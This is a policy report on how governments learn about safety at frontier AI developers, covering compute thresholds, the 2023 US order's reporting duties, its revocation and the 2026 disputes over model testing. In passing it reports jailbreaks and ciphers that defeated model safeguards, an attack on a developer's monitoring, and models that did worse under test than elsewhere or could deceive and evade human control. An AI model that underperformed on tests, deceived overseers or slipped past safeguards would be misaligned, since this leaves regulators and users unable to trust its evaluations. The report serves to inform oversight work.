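# How governments learn about safety at frontier AI developers: mandatory reporting and informal engagement

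## What does a government need to know about frontier AI developers, and how can it find out?

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Such a company tests its models before anyone outside sees them, chooses their safeguards, and often uses them in its own research before selling them. An official who has to prepare for a dangerous new capability, or respond to an accident, therefore depends on facts that the company holds. Governments have tried to get these facts through legal duties to report, written agreements, and informal contact between officials and company staff. Legislators and companies still disagree about how far informal contact can replace a legal duty.

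Laws need a more precise threshold than "highest level of capability", and most set it by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier developers as archived by AGORA, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the first run. Its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, carries "systemic risk".

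Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that this measure is appealing because big training runs need scarce chips and a great deal of energy, which outsiders can track, and because more compute has roughly predicted more capability. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for compute thresholds on the grounds that a rule based directly on dangerous capabilities would often come too late, since people tend to discover what a model can do only after training or even after release. But Caputo also warned that companies were finding other routes to capability, such as letting a model compute for longer on each question. SB 53 covers some of this by counting reinforcement learning, but it does not count computation after training.

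### Five kinds of information

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) provides an early list of what developers could report, and later work has added much about how companies use their own models. A government might want five kinds of information.

A government may want to know which models exist or are in preparation. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, including the compute, data and training objectives. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that without such notice, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. Barnett wants to keep open the option of halting AI development, but a government with much milder plans would need the same notice.

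A government also needs to know what the models can do, including whether they can find and exploit software flaws, help with biological weapons, deceive their users or pursue long plans. Much of the evidence comes from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful or forbidden things. Test results are less reliable than they look. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers, describes benchmarks that mismeasure the skill they are meant to test and experiments in which models did worse under test than elsewhere. So a developer only partly knows what its models can do, and a government can't learn more than that through any reporting channel.

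Officials may also ask how a company trains its models to refuse harmful requests, monitors users, vets staff, and protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who copies them has the model). Kolt and colleagues include cases where these procedures failed or the company did not adopt them, which a company would be most reluctant to put in writing.

A fourth kind concerns use inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Such systems often have fewer safeguards, as with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and more permissions, such as the ability to change code or launch training runs. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*,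 object that this definition is too narrow because it excludes a model once customers get access, even if the model still helps to train its successor. They count any model that does privileged work such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. For a government, it is more useful to define internal deployment broadly, as a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the company ever releases it.

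Charnock and colleagues turn this into questions an official could ask, such as how long the models work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how much of the company's computation goes to internal models. Companies already publish a little of this information. Anthropic disclosed that its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's own development, and that they reported an average fourfold productivity gain. In October 2026 the group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that would require firms to disclose how they use AI to build new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

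Finally, a government will want to know what has gone wrong, including near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but did not. Public records are little help with near misses. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports by 2024, but as Kolt and colleagues point out, it covers tangible harms from systems already in use, not near misses or vulnerabilities. When a near miss happens inside a laboratory, usually only the company knows about it.

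### Information asymmetry and the jurisdiction problem

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party knows much more than another about something that matters to both. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal tests, but they keep much of this information private. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything available to the public. Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold information, including trade secrets and security, so the gap can exist without bad faith.

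Bad faith can widen the gap between what companies know and what governments know, though. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, gives examples from tobacco and oil. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed doubt. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. These are two notorious industries viewed in hindsight, so they don't show how often companies behave this way, but they do show that a firm can hold accurate knowledge of a danger for decades while regulators rely on what it says publicly.

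Internal deployment adds a legal difficulty, which Kwon and Casper describe as circular. A regulator normally establishes that a law applies to an activity, then demands information, then judges whether the company has complied, then enforces the law. To establish that the law applies, it needs to know how much compute the company used, what the model can do, what the company uses it for, and whether it counts as "deployed". When a product is on sale, such facts reach the regulator through users, outside researchers, journalists and competitors. When a model never leaves the company, the regulator has to ask the company. But it often can't compel an answer until the law applies, and it needs the answer to establish whether the law applies.

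The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill from September 2025, would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but officials would need to know whom to ask. Its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only once a model leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore breach the disclosure requirement while running a powerful system internally for years, and nobody outside would find out unless an insider spoke.

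Kwon and Casper find that each of the partial remedies falls short. New York's RAISE Act makes large developers register with the state, so officials learn who the developers are but not what they are running. Incident reports arrive after a failure and leave out the ordinary operations that led up to it. California and New York both require regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but these give the company's conclusions without the data behind them. Powers to demand documents can reveal the most, but they help only officials who already suspect that there is something to demand.

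Governments can identify frontier AI developers fairly easily because they are few and famous. A legislature can also write a reporting duty that binds a company as soon as it crosses a compute threshold, even if no official has noticed, because the company can count its own compute. An honest company will then know what it must file, but the government still has to detect a dishonest one that keeps quiet. Models are harder to track than companies, since an official who knows that OpenAI exists may have no idea what is running on its servers this month.

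### Six channels

Mandatory reporting laws require companies to give the government specified information and penalise them if they don't. A 2023 US executive order created such a duty for the largest training runs, but it was revoked in January 2025. SB 53 and the EU AI Act impose reporting duties now. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sorts the possible requirements into four groups: notice before a frontier training run, information about physical and computer security, reports of large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and safety test results. The list omits internal use and incidents, both of which the state laws cover.

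In a voluntary agreement, a company promises information or access in writing but keeps the right to withdraw. The broadest such promise is in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024. Where signatories could not publish details, they promised to share them with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) quotes this pledge and treats it as an important step, but focuses on what it leaves open, namely what to share, when, and with whom. Until others settle these questions, each company decides them for itself.

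Personal contact is even less formal. An official might call a company's head of policy, a safety team might brief a ministry, or two former colleagues might compare notes. Nobody is obliged to take part in these exchanges, and they often leave no public record. This is much of their appeal, but it also makes them hard for outsiders to assess.

Government testing lets officials examine a developer's systems themselves instead of relying on the company's account. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, access to unreleased versions of the filters that screen their models' inputs and outputs. According to Charnock and colleagues, the government testers found ways round the filters, including ciphers and "universal jailbreaks" (prompts that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request), and the companies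 used the findings to strengthen their defences. Testers learn only about what the company gives them. Independent experts can do similar work. A researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the SI Force, a White House body, gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

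Companies also publish information that officials can read, in the reports that accompany new models and in their safety frameworks. Their commitments to disclose tend to include exceptions. Microsoft's framework commits it to publish a model's capabilities, evaluations and risk level while taking care with hazardous and commercially sensitive information, and Microsoft decides what is sensitive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 58% for transparency.

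Whistleblowers, employees who report wrongdoing from inside, may be the only source of information when a company hides a breach. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) argues for a central office that receives tips, investigates them and offers informants money or protection, as the US financial regulators do. Such an office has to attract tips and be able to process them. Kwon and Casper observe that it also depends on an employee who recognises the problem, understands that it matters to a regulator, and is willing to risk their career to report it. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many people who might notice something odd.

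### Six tests for comparing them

1. Does the channel cover every relevant developer? A government on excellent terms with three companies knows nothing from them about the fourth. Legal duties can miss developers too, if the threshold sits in the wrong place.

2. Does it bring bad news as well as good? Companies have reasons to hold bad news back, and Kolt and colleagues name two of them: damage to reputation and exposure to lawsuits. Compulsion does not automatically cure this. They add that a duty to disclose safety tests could deter some developers from testing rigorously in the first place.

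3. Is the content specific enough to act on? Regulators often prefer broad principles to detailed rules for a technology that changes quickly, but *From Principles to Rules* (2024) treats reporting as an exception, on the ground that the categories of information a government would request are already fairly clear.

4. Can anyone check it? A regulator may lack the underlying data, or may have the data and be unable to judge it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a scoring tool for criminal sentencing, where secrecy was the obstacle and forced disclosure could have removed it. With more capable systems, the argument goes, disclosure stops being enough because the overseer can no longer evaluate what it receives. The evidence is six cases, scored by the person who devised the scoring, so it supports the worry better than it supports any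 claim about where the change sets in.

5. Does it survive changes of people and politics? An official moves to another job and the phone calls stop. A president can cancel an order, as happened to the one of 2023 on the new president's first day in office. Statutes last longer, though legislatures can repeal them.

6. Who besides the recipient gets to see it? California exempts incident reports from its public records law but lets the receiving office pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Neither California, New York nor the EU has created a public register of incidents, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). A wide readership lets outsiders catch errors and lets other developers learn from a failure. It also gives a company more reason to write as little as possible.

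### The basic case on each side

One argument for mandatory reporting is that some companies would not report otherwise. California's legislature found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", even though the major ones had voluntarily published safety frameworks. In Congress, Representative Nathaniel Moran proposed in 2026 that developers be required to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The argument for the bill, in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, is that the United States has had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong". Requiring every developer to report also removes a disadvantage that Kolt and colleagues describe, in which a candid developer takes a business risk that its competitors avoid. Officials can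 learn very little from a company's silence when reporting is voluntary, but a company that files nothing when a report is required is either telling the government that nothing happened or breaking the law.

One argument for informal engagement is speed. Models improve from month to month, while major laws take years to draft and pass, so a law's definitions can be out of date by the time it takes effect. Officials can call a developer without first defining what must be reported. A call may also be franker than a filing, because lawyers will review any filing that could turn up in court, while an engineer on a call can mention that a test result looks strange and that nobody yet knows why. The official can ask a follow-up question and get a technical answer the same day, with little effort on either side. Informal contact can also cover important information that reporting rules leave out.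 In early December 2026, Hashim and colleagues report, the US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptography standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and SB 53 does not list the discovery of a weakness in encryption as a critical safety incident. But informal engagement depends on the company's willingness to talk. When a company doesn't call, an official who relies on calls can't tell whether there was nothing to report or the company chose not to report it.

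## What did the 2023 US order require companies to report?

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Most of the order instructed federal agencies about their own work, but Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require private companies to report on the most powerful models they were building or planned to build.

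Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, later described the gap in government knowledge that such reports could fill. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), an interview at a Washington research centre, he said the Defense Department had helped to pay for nuclear technology, space flight, radar and the early internet, which gave officials a close understanding of each. Private companies paid for frontier AI, and many in government understood it less well. He was explaining a later memorandum on national security, but the same reasoning applies to section 4.2.

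### Who had to report, and what

The main duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model. The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that was useful in many contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with such capabilities met the definition even if the version on sale had safeguards to stop people from using them.

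These companies had to report any current or planned training of such models and how they protected that training, physically and digitally, from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, and the measures they took to protect those weights. They had to supply the results of red-teaming and describe what they had done to meet safety objectives.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was supposed to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on a few named subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run tests, so a company that had never checked whether its model could help with a biological weapon had no result to report. Carrier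 Management, a trade magazine, reported in January 2024 that companies had committed to categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard. Officials could therefore receive two sets of results on the same danger with no good way to compare them.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves. The order also required Commerce to propose rules under which US cloud companies would report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models. That part was based on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

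Section 4.2 had no item for accidents, near misses or internal deployment. If read broadly, "ownership and possession" might have covered a theft of weights, and "activities related to training" might have covered a model that helped to train its successor, but a company's lawyers did not have to read either phrase that way.

### The thresholds, with a worked example

The order also set numerical thresholds, which applied until the Secretary of Commerce replaced them. They covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. They also covered clusters in one data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second.

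Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, which is roughly the speed of the Nvidia H100 chips that developers were buying at the time. Together they reach the cluster threshold exactly:

100,000 × 10^15 = 10^20 operations per second

At full speed, the time this cluster needs to reach the model threshold is:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

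No real training run keeps every chip fully busy. At a more realistic 40% utilisation, the cluster does 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second, so a company could use it to train a reportable model in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A company with half as many chips would not have to report its cluster, but it could still train a reportable model in about 58 days.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an analysis of leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do about 3 × 10^14 operations per second, so that cluster had less than a tenth of the order's threshold speed. At full speed for 100 days, it would have done about 7 × 10^25 operations, so GPT-4, the best-known model at the time, would have fallen below the order's threshold for models too.

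The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, and the example cluster would pass it in 17 minutes at full speed. A modest cluster of 1,000 such chips would need about three days at 40% utilisation. Officials would therefore learn almost nothing from reports of giant clusters about who was training biological models. It is also unclear how this threshold fitted the order's definition, since a model can use 10^23 operations without having tens of billions of parameters.

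### The Defense Production Act

A president can order companies to report only if Congress has granted the power to do so. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law passed during the Korean War. Presidents have mostly used it to get goods made, such as ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. When necessary to administer the Act, the president can also require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long used it to survey industries.

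The bureau did the same with AI on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, when it issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a law firm's note from that day, reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had spoken publicly about the plan at a Stanford event.

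Under the survey regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security reproduces for recipients, a company that gives aggregate figures when asked for specifics has not complied, and a private non-disclosure agreement does not excuse it from answering. If a company doesn't answer, the bureau can issue a subpoena and the government can ask a court to enforce it. Wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, though prison presumably is not. An official who wilfully discloses confidential answers faces the same maximum penalty. The bureau may excuse a company that has been in business for less than a year, among other grounds. This exemption is awkward because new AI laboratories can raise a great deal of money quickly.

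The choice of statute affected how the government justified its questions, which it presented as part of a study of the defence industry. In the Federal Register (2024), the bureau argued that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and security software would build AI models into their products. Officials therefore needed to know how many companies could make such models, whether the models were reliable, and how well their developers protected them from attack. The bureau said officials also needed to know about dangerous capabilities that adversaries might use, so the study covered tests of whether models could help with biological weapons.

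In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) argued that this stretched the Act too far. Mehra accepted that the Act's language on reports is broad, but pointed out that the power can be used only to enforce or administer the Act, whose purpose is to keep critical goods and services available for national defence. Past presidents had used the Act for shortages and crises, but AI was not in short supply. Mehra also argued that the order rested on vague concerns about ethics, transparency and bias, and that the reported information looked more useful for writing future regulations than for producing anything.

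Part of this objection is weak. The passages Mehra quotes about labelling AI content and about fraud and bias come from the order's opening sections, which introduce the whole document. Section 4.2 has its own statement of purpose, which names the national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Act also allows the government to study an industry when there is no shortage. And Mehra thought courts would probably defer to an order making AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, which is fairly close to what section 4.2 did.

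The objection is stronger against reporting "on an ongoing basis". A permanent duty to file test results looks more like supervision than like an industry study, which normally ends, and Congress had not passed a law to supervise AI developers. No court settled the question, because President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the same month Mehra's brief appeared.

### The proposal for quarterly reports

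A single survey goes out of date quickly in this field. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed replacing its January survey with a standing duty to report. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the January survey a "pilot survey".

Under the proposal, a company would email the bureau every quarter if it was carrying out a training run or cluster purchase above the thresholds, or planned to within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify a complete one. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing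 the bureau.

| | Order, October 2023 | Proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Models trained mainly on biological data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster network | Over 100 Gbit/s, in one data centre | Over 300 Gbit/s, with no single-site condition |
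| Timing | "Ongoing basis" | Quarterly notices, then answers to questions |

The phrase "without sparsity" makes clear that the count excludes the higher speeds manufacturers advertise for chips that can skip calculations involving zeros. Dropping the single-site condition matters more, since a company could otherwise avoid reporting a cluster by splitting it between two buildings and linking them with fast cables.

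The timetable allowed a company to finish a training run before having to report it. A company that decided on a new run on 16 April would not have to report it until 15 July, and the 29-day run in the example above would be over by then. In practice companies plan runs of this size well ahead, so an honest developer would usually have listed the run already. But a quarterly notice followed by a month for the company to answer questions is slow for a government that wants to act before training starts.

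The bureau's notice also lists "other information" about safety, reliability or national security risks as a fourth item that section 4.2 requires companies to report, but the White House text has no such item. The addition was significant because it would have let officials ask about incidents and internal use, which the order had left out.

The bureau estimated that reporting would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year, about the work of two and a half full-time employees. It put the number of companies above the thresholds at between zero and 15, a surprisingly wide range given that it had already surveyed them. If there were 15, each would spend about 330 hours a year. Mehra predicted much larger costs, from specialised staff to delayed products and lost ground against foreign competitors, but acknowledged having no dollar figures. The bureau had reason to keep its own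 estimate low, and answering hard technical questions may well take longer than it expected. Still, even ten times as many hours would be a small expense for companies that can afford 100,000 chips. The bureau's ordinary surveys take far more time in total. In 2025 it sought to extend its general permission for them, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, with 28,000 respondents at 11 hours each.

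Security is a more serious worry than paperwork because the answers would have put every leading developer's training plans, security measures and dangerous test results in one government office. The bureau recognised that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it.

Another weakness was that all the information came from the companies themselves. In its comment on the proposal, *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the research institute IAPS recommended adding a voluntary reporting route for individual employees and third parties. Officials could then have compared those reports with the companies' filings.

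The bureau never finalized the rule. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and AGORA still listed the rule as a proposal in a mid-November copy, about two months before the revocation. The rule would have added section 702.7 to the federal regulations on industrial surveys, but those regulations still ended at section 702.6 on 20 July 2026 in eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's online edition.

### What the government received

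According to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), developers of the most powerful systems had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large computing clusters. *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a note on the September proposal by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, also says that major developers and compute providers had answered the survey.

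The department did not give the number of companies, their names or anything they had disclosed. This was normal under the confidentiality rules, which may have made companies more willing to be frank. The rules also mean that nobody outside government can judge whether the reports were specific, contained bad news or were used by officials.

Some accounts say that no model crossed 10^26 operations before the order was revoked, which would seem to leave companies with little to report. This is roughly right for released models. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from public evidence, found that the first model in its dataset above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. In September 2024, the bureau had written that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

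But xAI very probably did much of Grok-3's training while the order was in force. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, only weeks before Grok-3 came out, and a run of that size takes weeks even on an enormous cluster, before any later training and testing. Epoch AI's dataset also covers only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate, so it would miss a large model that a company kept to itself. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that no publicly known model above the threshold came out before the revocation.

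Reports could have arrived even if no public model had crossed the threshold. The duty covered companies that intended to build such a model and the training they planned, so a developer preparing a run for 2025 had something to report in 2024. Owners of large clusters had to report them even if they had never been used for training. The bureau also chose which companies to survey, and did not have to wait for one to announce that it had crossed the threshold. The red-team results are harder to explain, because a company can't test a model that it has only planned. They must have come from models below the threshold or from models that were not yet public, and the department did not say which.

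### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

Mehra called the thresholds "artificial", and they could miss some of the most capable models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used about 3.4 × 10^25 operations to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a third of the threshold, with a plausible range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26. Yet the model was among the most capable available when Anthropic released it in early 2025. As Caputo had warned, companies had found ways to make models more capable besides using more training compute.

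A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If such trends continue, it projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, many of which would be well behind the frontier. The order allowed for this by requiring the Secretary to update the technical conditions regularly, but the department kept 10^26 in its September 2024 proposal, which was its main chance to change the threshold.

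Enforcement is difficult too, because outsiders can't measure training compute precisely. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4, a later Anthropic model, was trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, a range that includes the threshold. If a company with such a model had filed nothing, nobody could have told from public evidence whether it had broken the rule. The cluster reports would have helped. An official who knows that a company ran a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second for three months can calculate that, at 40% utilisation, it performed about 3 × 10^26 operations, and can ask what they were for.

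The best defence of the threshold is that it only had to identify, before training, which companies should answer questions, not which models were dangerous. The proposed rule made this explicit by applying to any training run above 10^26 operations, whatever the model's abilities. A developer whose harmless model crossed the line would spend some hundreds of hours on paperwork, which is less serious than the risk that a dangerous model below the line might go unreported. This is an argument for setting the threshold lower, as the order did for biological models, even though many of the reports would be of little interest.

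## What was lost when the order was revoked?

On 20 January 2025, President Trump's first day back in office, *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 of Joe Biden's orders and memoranda, including the AI order, which was item (ggg) on the list. Trump gave reasons for the list as a whole, mostly about diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, and none concerned AI.

The administration gave its reasons relating to AI three days later. Executive Order 14179 (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*) made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any actions under the old order that conflicted with this policy, and to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) described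 the old order as "onerous and unnecessary government control" that would stifle innovation.

The White House neither singled out the reporting duty for criticism nor estimated its cost, which the Bureau of Industry and Security had expected to be small. Officials also objected more broadly that exaggerated fears were producing rules that would hold the industry back. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes Vice President JD Vance telling a Paris summit in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, blamed a "doomer industrial complex". Someone who holds this view will object to a reporting duty even if complying takes only a few hours.

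Section 4.2 had only required companies to report tests they chose to run, so Platformer overstates the change when it writes that the January orders "effectively ended safety testing requirements". Trump also left the Defense Production Act in place, so the bureau kept its power to survey companies and lost only the instruction to use it on AI.

### What replaced each report

Between January 2025 and mid-2026, no other channel entitled the federal government to receive this information in confidence. The table shows the nearest substitute for each item.

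| What companies had to report | Nearest substitute | Compulsory | Federal | Confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current and planned training runs | Notice to the European Commission of models above 10^25 operations, from August 2025 | Yes | No | Largely |
| Security of training, and protection of weights | Safety frameworks that California makes large developers publish, from January 2026 | Yes | No | No |
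| Who owns and holds the weights | No regular channel | – | – | – |
| Red-team results | Testing by CAISI, under agreements with some companies | No | Yes | Largely |
| Measures to meet safety objectives | CAISI's tests of safeguards, for some companies | No | Yes | Largely |
| Large computing clusters | Company announcements and estimates by outside researchers | No | No | No |

The first two substitutes did little for officials in Washington. The European notice goes to Brussels and concerns models meant for the European market. The California frameworks are public, but companies may redact them, and federal officials see the same redacted text as everyone else.

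The AI Diffusion Rule would have partly replaced the reports on who held model weights. Commerce published it a week before Trump took office. It put export controls on some weights, so a company would have had to apply to the department before sending them abroad. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the rule that month, calling Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

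The public evidence on how well companies protected their weights was poor. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* reports that when researchers scored 16 companies on their voluntary commitments, eleven got zero for securing weights. Outsiders can mostly score only what companies disclose, so a company that got zero may have protected its weights well without saying so publicly. The order required any company building a model above the threshold to tell the government how it protected its weights.

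Large clusters are hard to hide, and researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere can estimate their capacity from public evidence. But these researchers usually can't tell what a company is running on the chips. The order's training reports would have helped to show that.

The government lost the least information on red-team results, at least from companies willing to talk. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had been working with US agencies on pre-release testing for nearly two years, so this work had continued after the revocation. But Platformer reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI did not announce until May 2026 that they would give CAISI early access to their models. For more than 15 months before that, no federal rule or announced agreement of this kind required them to show officials a test result.

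### The change of view in spring 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos to 12 selected partners, then to about 40 more. The model could find unknown flaws in heavily studied software and combine them into complete attacks without human help. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Anthropic worked with national security agencies on this limited release. On 17 April an official said Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, would meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the model (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*).

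By early May the White House was considering formal reviews of new models before release. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes Kevin Hassett, the president's senior economic adviser, as saying that companies might release models once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Tech Brew's *The AI laissez-faire era may be over* attributes the change of view to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as well as Mythos. It also reports that Sacks had left his post in late March and that Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, both more concerned with security, had taken over his role. It is hard to separate the effect of the models from that of the new people.

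Tech Brew observes that much of what the White House was now considering had been in the order it revoked. This is true of safety evaluations and reports on risky models. But a review like the one for new drugs would give the government more control than Biden's order did, because officials could block a model's release instead of only receiving information about it.

The Trump administration settled for voluntary testing, which was much less than the revoked order had required. On 21 May, the White House called off the signing of an order on voluntary testing about three hours before it was due to take place. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks had telephoned the president that morning with worries that a voluntary system would harden into licensing, although the draft explicitly ruled out any licensing requirement. It quotes Dean Ball, a former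 White House adviser on AI, who called the alternative "opaque and essentially lawless", with officials getting access through back channels on terms set case by case. On 2 June, Trump signed a version of the order. It asks companies to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

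### The export-control directive of 12 June

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Anthropic had told the government about the Fable release several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The US government had also helped red-team Fable's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

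Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way to get round the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear what these companies told officials. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that they also found a workaround, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

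A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials telephoned at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving details. A letter from the Commerce Department followed at 5:21 p.m., also without specifics. Anthropic wrote that evening that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. An administration official disputed this account, telling Axios that officials had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. Another official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless, and a source told the outlet that the company had brushed off the first warnings. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had ever refused to fix anything. These sources are anonymous and have a stake in the dispute, and there is no public record of the calls against which to check their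 accounts.

The letter required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

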